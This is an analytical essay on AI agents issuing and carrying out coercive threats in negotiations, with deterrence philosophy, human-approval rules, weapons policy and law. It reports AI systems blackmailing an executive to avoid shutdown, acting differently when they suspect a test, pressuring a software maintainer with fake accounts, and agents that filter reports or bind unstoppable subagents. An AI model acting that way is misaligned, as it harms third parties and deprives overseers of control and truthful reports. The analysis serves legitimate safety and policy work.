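Gangs have published the data of several well-known organizations that refused to pay. The Berlin state government rejected a demand for 30 bitcoin, and the gang Rhysida released about 5.8 terabytes of the government's files. The Swiss train maker Stadler refused to pay $12.3 million, and the gang Everest then leaked 201 gigabytes, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports. These cases can't be used to estimate q, because a refusal would rarely make the news if no leak followed.

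Gangs are less reliable about keeping promises to victims who pay. When police broke up the LockBit gang in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. The South African company MIP Holdings paid to have its stolen data deleted, and the gang later listed MIP's clients on its leak site to extort them too. ASCII.jp's interview mentions a victim who paid eight times.

Coveware links the falling payment rate to victims' growing awareness of such outcomes, and Chainalysis also credits better incident response and closer attention from regulators. The decline therefore probably reflects many companies deciding that they gain too little by paying, rather than committing themselves never to pay.

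Schwarz and Sonin show that a target in this position can sometimes do better by paying in instalments, as some medieval cities did with stronger neighbours, because the threatener then loses future payments if it attacks. Data thieves, however, usually want a single sum. A gang would probably get paid more often if it could prove that its software would delete the files after payment. Trustworthy agents could therefore make extortion more profitable by making extortionists' promises believable.

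### What cheap agents change

Criminals already use AI in extortion. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, and that Claude had helped choose the ransom amounts and write the demands. A month earlier, the security company EclecticIQ described a ransomware group that advertised an AI negotiating tool to its partners, though the advertisement doesn't prove that the tool worked. In July 2026 researchers identified JadePuffer, a campaign that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, is believed to be the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI.

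The larger effect may be on the number of targets. Agents could make it worthwhile to extort small companies, just as Pactum's agents made it worthwhile for Walmart to negotiate with small suppliers. Suppose only one small company in 20 would pay 4, and carrying out a threat costs 0.1. A thousand threats would then bring in 200 and cost 95 to execute, leaving about 0.1 per target. If each approach took human work costing 1, the extortionist would lose money. If an agent did the work for 0.01, the extortionist would make a profit, and 950 companies would suffer the threatened harm.

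Even with cheap agents, the Danish threat would be unprofitable under the same conditions, because 950 campaigns at 2 each would cost 1,900, far more than the 200 the threats brought in. Cheap agents are better suited to threats of harm that is cheap to carry out, such as publishing files. Thieves are already turning to such threats without agents. A Nord Security researcher says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (2026) that stealing data without encrypting it lets one group hit many victims at once.

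Targets can use agents too. If a widely used negotiating product refused extortion by default, and its maker could prove this, threateners would easily recognise its customers, and the share of refusers could pass two thirds within a few months. The maker would still have to decide what counts as extortion, and customers would be harmed whenever their agents mistook a legitimate claim for extortion and refused to discuss it.

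## When a faithfully executed threat is not what the principal wanted

Suppose the Danish managers bind their agent in May, the rival refuses to leave, and the advertisements appear on 1 July. The managers now wish they could stop them. But the agent did exactly what they told it to, so they can't say that it malfunctioned, and it isn't obvious that they have any other complaint.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni call a conflict *unendorsed* if the principal, reflecting at the time of deploying the agent, would not have approved of it. By this definition, the campaign is endorsed if the managers would have approved of it in May after thinking it over properly, and unendorsed if they would not have, however they feel about it in July.

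An outcome can be bad even if the principal endorses it. Managers who knowingly set out to ruin a rival endorse the result, and the rival still loses 10. The three researchers leave such cases aside because they want to know whether technical work on conflict adds anything to work on intent alignment, and neither kind of work can stop people from wanting conflict. They also admit that "on reflection" is vague.

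### How an aligned agent gets there

The researchers use a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events produce a failure. An intent-aligned agent ends up in unendorsed conflict only if two things go wrong. First, the agent lacks an ability it needs to avoid the conflict or misunderstands what its principal wants. Second, asking the principal fails to prevent the conflict.

The agent might lack a way to verify the other side's secrets, or a way out of incompatible commitments. It might also misunderstand a simple preference, such as how much the managers would mind the campaign, or a preference about how the agent should think. The Danish managers have probably never considered whether their agent should try to work out what the rival predicts about it, or how far it should trust that reasoning. If the question comes up in the negotiation, the agent has to guess what they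 would want.

Asking the managers is a powerful safeguard if it works. Suppose the agent would otherwise make a serious mistake of this kind in 10% of negotiations, and asking would catch eight out of ten of these mistakes. Asking would then reduce the share of negotiations that go wrong from 10% to 2%.

### Why asking the principal can fail

The firm may have delegated everything to the agent on purpose, because a rival that expects the agent to consult the firm's managers also expects those managers to back down.

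The firm can sometimes allow a chance of consultation. Let c be the chance that the agent consults the managers after a refusal, and assume that they always cancel. Then q is 1 − c. For a given threat, the more the firm demands, the smaller c must be. A rival that would lose 4 by leaving concedes if q is above 0.4, so the firm can keep c at anything below 0.6, provided a device that it can't override decides whether the consultation happens. A rival that would lose 8 by leaving concedes only if q is above 0.8, so c must be below 0.2.

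Consultation lets the managers correct an agent that has misunderstood them, but it also lets them change their minds. The firm wants to give up only the second, but both happen through the same channel. Even if the agent could ask only "Have I misunderstood you?", managers who simply wanted to save 2 would answer yes, and the rival can predict that. So a firm that delegates fully to make its threat believable also loses its chance to correct honest mistakes, unless somebody other than the managers can judge what counts as one.

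The agent may even do this to itself. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that powerful AIs might make credible commitments by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. The Danish agent could be faithful to its managers' current wishes and still launch a bound subagent in May because that looked like the best way to get the rival out of Denmark. When the managers told it to stop the campaign in July, the agent would still be faithful to them but unable to call off the subagent.

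Asking can also come too late. An early agent might lock in a way of bargaining that can't cope with private information, and better advice afterwards would not undo this. The prepaid booking is a small example. It has no provision for an auditor's certificate that the rival can't afford to leave, and the managers can't add such a provision in July.

In a catastrophe, an AI system may be unable to consult its principals. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for a situation in which its leaders could no longer respond. An AI system in that position would have to act on its existing understanding of its principals' wishes, including any errors in it.

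Even if the principal answers, the agent may have changed what the principal wants. If months of the agent's briefings have made the managers more hostile to the rival, their approval in July is no longer an independent check on the agent.

*Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argues that agents aligned with different people will have conflicting aims, because people want incompatible things, and that these agents will act far too quickly for any existing human procedure to settle the disputes. This argument applies better to automated systems answering each other's moves than to a threat with a deadline weeks away.

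### Intending what one would not do

Deliberate delegation is the strangest of these failures because the managers can see in May that they will want to stop the campaign in July. Philosophers first studied the underlying problem in the context of nuclear deterrence.

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because a bluff would probably be discovered. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people, and the nation knows it would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka argues that it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. Normally the main effect of an intention is the act that follows from it, so people judge the two together. A deterrent intention also affects what somebody else does, and if it succeeds, the intended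 act never happens.

Kavka then finds that a rational and morally good person *cannot* form this intention, because such a person sees conclusive reasons against retaliating. To protect the country, he might have to corrupt himself, for instance by arranging to become vengeful. Or he can hand control of the punishment to what Kavka calls a retaliation-agent, which might be a person known to be eager to punish or a machine that retaliates automatically. The defender who corrupts himself makes his own future self a third kind of retaliation-agent.

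*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) presents the problem without a war or an enemy. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you would drink anything. You are free to change your mind once you have been paid.

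The money offered is harder to collect than it looks. You know that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so at midnight you can't intend to. Kavka concludes that reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

You could escape the puzzle by hiring a hitman to kill you if you didn't drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids this and similar tricks. The firm has no such contract with its Danish rival, so it can use a bound agent, a milder version of the hitman. The managers then don't have to intend anything about July. The philosopher David Lewis makes the same point about deterrence in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), which lists automatic retaliation among the methods that avoid the paradox, because nobody has to form the intention.

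So delegation solves the managers' psychological problem, but it doesn't settle how they should judge the campaign once it runs. The execution may also not be fully automatic, because an agent built on a language model can reason about its orders. Whether it runs the advertisements might depend on whether it thinks carrying out a failed threat can be rational.

### Gauthier's defence, and his retreat

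In 1984, David Gauthier defended carrying out deterrent threats, arguing that if it was rational to adopt a policy of deterrence, one cannot consistently call the actions it requires irrational. Lewis replied that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so the first can be right while the second is wrong. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) reports that Kavka and Lewis treat whether a threat is justified and whether carrying it out is justified as logically independent questions, whereas Gauthier and Dworkin hold that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

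Ten years later Gauthier withdrew much of this. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) compares threats with assurances. Suppose two farmers would each gain by helping with the other's harvest, and you help me this week because I assured you that I would help you later. Keeping my word leaves me worse off than breaking it, but still better off than if I had never given it, so I can rationally keep it. By contrast, if the Danish firm runs the campaign after its threat has failed, it is worse off than if it had retreated and worse off than if it had never made the threat.

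Gauthier rejects the reply that the firm should stand by its threat because the threat was a good bet in May. The firm has since learned from the refusal that its course of action did not serve its aims, and it would be ignoring that knowledge if it carried out the threat anyway.

Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm that punishes every competitor who cuts prices may be better off overall even when one punishment costs more than it gains. Suppose the Danish firm threatens ten rivals and nine leave. It has earned 36, and a campaign against the tenth reduces this to 34, which is still far better than having no policy, so Gauthier considers the campaign rational. But if the campaign would cost 50, the policy would leave the firm worse off than if it had never threatened anyone, and the campaign would be irrational. He calls such threats apocalyptic and concludes that a rational agent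 could not sincerely make one.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, thinks even this kind of defence fails. Suppose you and I are alone on a desert island, and neither of us can hide our intentions. You have made yourself someone who always carries out his threats, and you hope to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb. My only defence is to become someone who ignores all threats, and I manage it. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut.

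If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, I should ignore the threat, keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this, but later added that the disposition must also have made one's life go better overall, including the past. Parfit replies with a case in which ignoring threats once saved my life and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. On the revised view I should still refuse to give up the coconut, just because refusing used to be good for me. Parfit finds this unbelievable, and concludes that it can be rational to give oneself a disposition and irrational to act on it.

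The same goes for threateners. When Gauthier wrote in 1984 that a deterrer sticks to her guns because the expected value of her policy depended on her willingness to do so, Parfit responded: "why should she remain faithful now?" The 36 that the Danish firm earned from nine rivals is already in its account on 1 July, like the billionaire's million, and the campaign against the tenth adds nothing to it. (A campaign that frightened future rivals would be another matter, since the firm would then gain from running it.)

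Parfit and Lewis are more convincing about the act itself, since it is hard to see why past gains should be a reason to spend 2 on nothing. But this does not show that the managers were wrong to bind the agent. Parfit regards the bad acts that follow from a useful disposition as unwelcome side effects, and a person can accept a policy without welcoming its side effects. So the managers can consistently say that they were right to bind the agent and that the campaign is pointless.

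Kavka's difference between reasons to commit to a threat and reasons to carry it out also applies to Denmark. Much of his moral argument does not, because his nation is trying to prevent a terrible injustice, while the firm only wants a competitor's customers.

### Four campaigns

Suppose four firms each threatened a rival through an agent, and each ended up with a campaign its managers regret. Three had bound their agents to carry out the threat, and the fourth had not.

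At one firm, the managers had good evidence that one rival in five would refuse. The threat was worth 2.8 on average (a four-in-five chance of gaining 4 and a one-in-five chance of losing 2), and they approved it knowing the risk. Their rival refused. On the most natural reading, this conflict is endorsed, since the managers would give the same order again on the same evidence.

People can dispute this because the managers approved the gamble but may not have approved the conflict. If someone had asked them in May whether it would make sense to run the campaign after a refusal, they would have said no. The three researchers describe unendorsed conflict as the result of a *sequence of decisions* that the principals would not endorse, which suggests judging the gamble as a whole. Somebody who follows Lewis and judges each step separately could reply that the managers endorsed the order but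 not the campaign.

The other reason is that it is unclear how much the managers are assumed to know when they reflect. If they know how the rival will answer, they will never approve a threat that ends in a campaign, so every threat executed at a loss becomes unendorsed. The term would then no longer separate bad luck from bad design. The term is more useful if reflection means reasoning better about the evidence available in May.

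At another firm, the agent also estimated that one rival in five would refuse, but the true figure was four in five. At that rate, the threat loses 0.8 on average. This is unendorsed conflict if careful thought in May would have exposed the mistake, for example because the agent had overlooked that most of these rivals had just signed ten-year leases. But suppose the managers knew that the estimate might be wrong, and reasonably saw a one in ten chance that the true figure was four in five. They would then have expected 26% of rivals to refuse, and the threat would still have been worth 2.44. In that case, the threat was a well-judged gamble that lost, even though the estimate was wrong.

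The managers can't tell from a single refusal whether the estimate was wrong. A refusal is four times as likely if the estimate was wrong as if it was right, so it raises their probability that the estimate was wrong from 10% to about 31%. They would need to see more rivals' answers to be sure.

At a third firm, the advertisements also ruined a small Danish workshop that made goods for the rival. The managers would have vetoed this, but nobody had told the agent about the workshop, and it assumed that they cared only about the two companies. The execution is unendorsed because the agent misread its principal, and under full delegation it could not ask the question that would have corrected it. That verdict holds only if the managers would have vetoed the *threat* itself, since a principal can hate an outcome and still endorse threatening it, as Kavka's nation does when it intends to retaliate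 even though it would hate to kill innocent people. If the managers would have accepted a one-in-five chance of ruining the workshop, they are in the same position as the gamblers who lost.

The fourth firm's managers told their agent only to press the rival, and to check with them before doing anything expensive. For two months the agent forwarded every rude message from the rival and left out the polite ones. When it asked the managers in July, they told it to run the campaign, and they didn't regret this until the autumn. The agent had followed both its original instruction and the managers' wishes at the time. The conflict is still unendorsed if the managers, shown in May how their views would change, would have rejected the process. It helps here to judge endorsement by the managers' views at deployment, because in July they would have called the campaign their own decision.

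But people also change their minds for good reasons. If the agent had truthfully reported that the rival was stealing designs, the managers might have been right to become angrier, and their views in May would be a poor standard. Using their views from May also doesn't help if the agent had already been advising them for a year before they gave it the Danish job. The answer then depends on what counts as proper reflection, which nobody has defined precisely.

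### Would an aligned agent advise against it?

One objection is that a capable agent that was trying to help would foresee these problems. It would check its estimate, ask about the workshop, warn its managers that they might regret binding it, and recommend against the threat if the risks were too high. Intent alignment and ordinary competence would then be enough.

Clifton and his co-authors accept part of this. They expect an intent-aligned system to try to find out what its overseers want, particularly before doing anything irreversible. But they argue that the system's advice to its overseers may be missing or useless when it matters, since AI systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they are good at bargaining. The advice may also distort the overseers' thinking. The researchers therefore propose, among other things, a manual for overseers, which might tell them to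 keep their systems away from some kinds of reasoning, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

They also concede that aligned assistants could later do much of the research on avoiding conflict, so people working today should put off whatever can wait. But Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that successful alignment does not sufficiently address bargaining failure, that we cannot safely delegate the solution to the AI systems, and that their developers are better placed to coordinate than more far-sighted successors would be. Torges may be right partly because, as Kokotajlo's commitment races suggest, a system clever enough to understand the problem may also be clever enough to see an advantage in committing first.

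The objection has some force for commercial threats. A competent adviser would probably have caught the overlooked leases and asked about the workshop. Advice would not have prevented the well-judged gamble, because an honest adviser would have said the threat was worth making despite a one-in-five chance that the managers would regret it. The managers who read only the rude messages were already getting advice.

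An aligned adviser also works for the firm, so it has no reason to count the rival's loss of 10 unless the managers do. Even perfect advice would therefore not resolve conflicts that principals endorse. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* concludes that only democratic procedures, which everyone affected accepts, could settle these conflicts.

The timing of the advice matters too. If the agent tells the managers in June that it has found the workshop, but they have already made the campaign impossible to cancel, they can only warn the workshop's owner.

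## Requiring human authorization before coercive action

The Danish workshop would have been safe if the agent had needed permission on 1 July from a manager who knew about the workshop. Armies and AI developers have both written rules that require a human decision before a machine can cause harm. How such a rule affects a threat depends mainly on when the human decides.

A manager could decide in May, before the agent sends the threat. She could decide after the refusal, so that no campaign runs unless she approves it. Or the agent could wait two days after the refusal and then run the campaign unless she vetoes it.

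| When the human decides | If nobody answers | What the human can stop | q in the Danish case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the threat | No threat | Threats the firm does not want to make | Near 1, if the firm then binds the agent |
| After a refusal, before execution | No campaign | Any campaign | 0, if managers follow the firm's interest |
| By veto during a delay | The campaign runs | Campaigns that somebody notices in time | Anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on who holds the veto |

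If the manager reads every message, a veto rule and an approval rule have the same result, because she prefers 0 to −2 under both. If she is on holiday and doesn't respond, an approval rule blocks the campaign, but a veto rule lets it go ahead.

### What approval does to the threat

Managers who consider only the firm's payoffs would never approve a campaign after a refusal. Real managers are sometimes angry, so suppose they approve 30% of the campaigns their agents propose (q = 0.3). A rival that knows this expects to lose 3 by refusing and 4 by leaving, so it stays in Denmark. The firm loses 0.6 on average by making the threat and would do better not to make it.

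Some firms may threaten anyway because they overrate their resolve. A hundred such threats would win no concessions and lead to 30 campaigns. If the firms had bound their agents to carry out every threat and one rival in ten still refused, there would be only ten campaigns, but 90 rivals would have lost their Danish business. So occasional approval protects rivals only if firms understand how much it weakens their threats.

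The firm could still succeed with a demand that costs the rival less than 3. It could also keep its original demand and plan a campaign that costs the rival 14 instead of 10, if its managers would approve it as often.

The rule weakens extortion, as people who dislike extortion intend, but it also weakens threats that most people would want to succeed, and in the same way. Suppose the firm could gain 4 by stealing the rival's designs, and the rival threatens a lawsuit that would cost the firm 10 but cost the rival more than it could recover. If the rival's board would approve the lawsuit only 30% of the time, stealing the designs gains the firm 1 on average. A government that wants to deter an invasion has the same problem on a larger scale.

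An approval rule could separate deterrence from extortion if the people approving treated them differently. If a board would approve 80% of lawsuits against thieves but only 10% of campaigns against peaceful competitors, the firm's threats would deter theft but would not work for extortion. Outsiders would have to know this about the board, though, and a firm planning extortion would claim that its board was much more likely to approve such campaigns.

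### Deciding in May

The firm avoids part of the dilemma if humans decide whether to authorize a threat before the agent makes it, and the agent is then free to carry it out. A board that disapproves of coercion refuses, so the agent never threatens the rival. If the board wants to deter theft, it approves the threat, which stays fully credible because nobody has to approve the lawsuit again when it has become a waste of money.

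The drawback is that the board decides without knowing what will happen by July. It may not have heard of the workshop, and it can't know whether the rival will have closed its shops but still be listed in the business register. A narrow approval limits the damage. The board could authorize advertisements against one company in named newspapers, up to a fixed budget, and let the permission lapse on 15 July.

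The firm could also let an outsider veto a campaign, but only if the rival has in fact left, the agent has its facts wrong, or the campaign would hit a third party. Unlike ordinary consultation, this would correct the agent's mistakes without letting the managers change their minds. If the outsider stopped one campaign in ten, q would be 0.9, which is enough to persuade even a rival that would lose 8 by leaving. The weakness is that the outsider may not be independent, since the firm presumably pays its fees and on 1 July would welcome a veto on any ground.

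### Autonomous weapons

Military rules mostly rely on advance approval too. The main US text, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the department left "appropriate" undefined in both the original directive and the 2023 revision.

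Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, but nobody has to approve each attack. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes such weapons as systems that, once a human activates them, select and attack targets without further permission. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit or when.

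The directive does send some decisions back to a human. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get more input from the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching functions off. A commercial agent could likewise act alone within the limits of its approval and ask a human when events fall outside them.

Two of the directive's exceptions matter for coercion. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or very numerous attacks need no senior review, so the directive already waives that review where human approval would be slowest. It also does not apply to cyber operations, although an AI agent that threatened a foreign company or ministry would most likely do its damage over a network.

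President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered in June that the American directive be updated within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a published replacement. The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is closer to a veto than to approval. It also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or prevent its use, so a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI could not serve as the outsider with a veto. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products.

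Military targeting doctrine revised in April envisions systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them, according to Bloomberg reporting in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine and the official's reply can both be true, since the chapter describing these systems concerns the future.

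Congress is considering a bill that would write parts of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill, too, leaves open what human judgment would involve.

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". States will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and settle its legal form only afterwards, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel did not, and they could block such rules because the convention works by consensus. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi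 Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed more specific rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have unpredictable effects. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the targets, the area and the time for which they stay active, and require an effective way to deactivate them. Its reason, as Al Bayan explains, is that a soldier's status can change within seconds. A fighter who drops his weapon and surrenders is protected from that moment, even if a commander approved the attack that morning. Less is at stake for the Danish rival, but its status also changes when it closes its last shop on 30 June.

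All these rules concern the use of force, so a government could follow them all and still let an AI write its threats.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have promised more on nuclear weapons. According to Horowitz, the United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. He cites a July 2022 joint paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, in which the three Western states promised to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. China's statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms.

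The wording leaves room for argument. In the Estonia surveys, Putin had personally ordered the automatic launch, so a Russian spokesman could have said that a human made the decision. The 2022 paper would rule that system out because it also requires human control of execution, but an agreement that covers only the decision might not. Russia, which built Perimeter, is not among Horowitz's examples.

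These are statements of policy, which later leaders can drop. NSPM-11 rescinded an earlier American memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from nuclear launch decisions. The repeal removed one written version of the rule, but it does not show that the United States has changed its nuclear policy.

Human control weakens these states' deterrence less than one would expect from the Danish numbers. The q a target will tolerate falls as the threatened harm grows, so a president who might hesitate can still deter an attack, but only if he would have weapons left to launch. Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its forces would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. If so, the states with the most reason to automate would be those that fear losing their weapons or their leaders in the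 first hour.

### Rules for commercial agents

Nothing comparable exists for companies yet. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) describes a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that Microsoft published that month for its own models. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that behaved this way would wait for a missing approval, and nobody could bind it to ignore an order to stop. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to revise it to guide development from 2027.

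Anthropic's planned norms for negotiating agents would deal more directly with the timing of approval. The company has been asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side, according to Clubic. It is also studying when an agent should return to its user, how insistent it should be and how far it should trust other agents, according to The Insider's summary of the same Financial Times report. The signed mandate that Anthropic has considered would give the agent approval in advance, while checking with the user mid-negotiation would get approval before the next step. Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't known whether either rule would treat a threat differently from a low offer.

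An agent bargaining for a used bicycle doesn't need the user to approve every counteroffer, but it could ask before sending a message that announces harm to someone. Such messages are hard to take back, and they are rare enough in ordinary bargaining that asking wouldn't become a nuisance.

### Who answers for the threat

Managers also have legal reasons to want that question. In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes that there are reasonable grounds for it and that menaces are a proper way to reinforce it. It doesn't matter whether that person would carry out the threat personally, so saying that the agent will do it doesn't help a manager.

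Blackmail is complete once somebody makes the demand. If the Danish threat counted as blackmail, a manager first asked for approval on 1 July would be asked at least a month after the crime. Cancelling the campaign might persuade a judge to be lenient. It is uncertain whether the threat would count, because companies routinely press each other hard, but a demand that a competitor abandon a national market would also interest competition authorities.

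If an agent came up with a threat by itself and no manager approved it, prosecutors would have to show that somebody at the firm intended the threat, or learned of it and kept the proceeds, because blackmail requires a state of mind and software can't stand trial. Some managers may therefore prefer an agent that doesn't ask for authorization, since a signed approval is strong evidence against whoever signed it.

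Civil liability is harder to avoid. Under agency law, a principal is liable for what it authorized, and often for what outsiders could reasonably believe it had authorized. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a court may treat its messages as the firm's own, much as the Canadian tribunal did with Air Canada's chatbot. According to Clubic, Anthropic said in April that no legal or political framework yet exists for AI that buys and sells on people's behalf.

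Binding an agent also fits poorly with agency law. In both American and French law, a principal can generally withdraw an agent's authority at any time, with exceptions such as powers granted as security for a debt. A human representative who ran the campaign after the firm had dismissed him would be acting without authority. Software that nobody could stop would run the campaign even after the firm withdrew its authority, and the firm would struggle to disown a campaign it had deliberately made impossible to cancel.

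### Coercion nobody asked for

Requiring approval before a threat matters even for firms that would never order one, because AI agents have threatened people on their own initiative in experiments. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody had told the model to threaten anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

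The researchers built the story so that the model had few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have noticed that it was a story. When Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether it was being tested, it blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

These models are now old, and training has improved. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Anthropic reported that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training them on cases resembling the test also improved their scores on it, but not on separate audits. A low score on a familiar blackmail test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a negotiation that no test covers.

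In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in October, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer's agent would have been more restricted.

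When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would persist outside a test.

An approval rule works only if coercion is recognised. The blackmail emails were clearly threats, but a rule that covers only threats might miss fake accounts that badger a volunteer into accepting code, which involves deception and social pressure but perhaps no announced harm. The agent doing the badgering is also a poor judge of whether it needs permission. The same model condemned the attack when asked about it separately, so a second copy that only reads outgoing messages might catch some of the first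 copy's coercion, though the institute's finding does not show how reliably.

### Whether the human notices

Human authorization adds little if the person approves whatever the machine proposes. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and *algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject that advice even when it is good. The most relevant recent experiment found less automation bias among future officers than many people feared.

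Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to decide within seconds whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the figures were about 8% and 18%.

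Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the gap, but the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The cadets did respond to evidence of quality, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing.

Both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably overstates their aversion to the advice because it counts people as following it only if they switched their answer. The cadets' total of 516 trials is close to the 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were included, so many of the cadets counted as not following the advice may have been right the first time and kept their answer.

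Wrongly overruling a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

The cadets in the experiment could probably judge the agent's advice more easily than a manager using an approval screen could. Each cadet formed an opinion before seeing the advice, and the picture contained enough information to check it. A manager who opens a request to run the Danish campaign sees the agent's recommendation first, and most of what she knows about the rival may come from the agent's summaries. The firm could follow the experiment's order by asking her what she would do before showing her the agent's proposal. Horowitz expects overconfidence in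 a technology to be worst early in its life, so asking first may matter most in the next few years.

### Too fast and too many

Approval takes time, and some opponents won't wait. According to the revised American targeting doctrine, the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". This argument is strongest for shooting down incoming missiles, where the directive already relaxes its rules. It is weak for threats like the Danish one, because a deadline that gives the target time to comply usually gives a manager time to think.

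The number of requests is a bigger problem in commerce. A manager who reviews 300 requests in eight hours has 96 seconds for each. If one is a threat and the other 299 concern delivery dates, she will probably approve it with the rest. Agents can produce requests faster than any firm can hire people to read them, and Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failures they worry about. The software around an agent can include approval checkpoints, so a firm can require approval for threats and harmful acts but not for delivery dates.

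A human veto is also useless unless someone is watching the system closely enough to exercise it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The survey sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

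### Rivals without the rule

A firm that requires approval may worry about competitors that don't, because their threats would have a q near 1 while its own would have a q near 0. The doctrine makes a similar argument when it cites adversaries' advances in AI.

The disadvantage is narrower than it sounds. If the Danish rival has to ask its board before harming anyone, it is no easier to push out of Denmark, because its decision to stay or leave doesn't depend on its own power to threaten. It loses the ability to extort others, though it may not want to do that anyway. It also loses some ability to retaliate, which it may need, but the board could restore most of this by approving specific acts of retaliation in advance.

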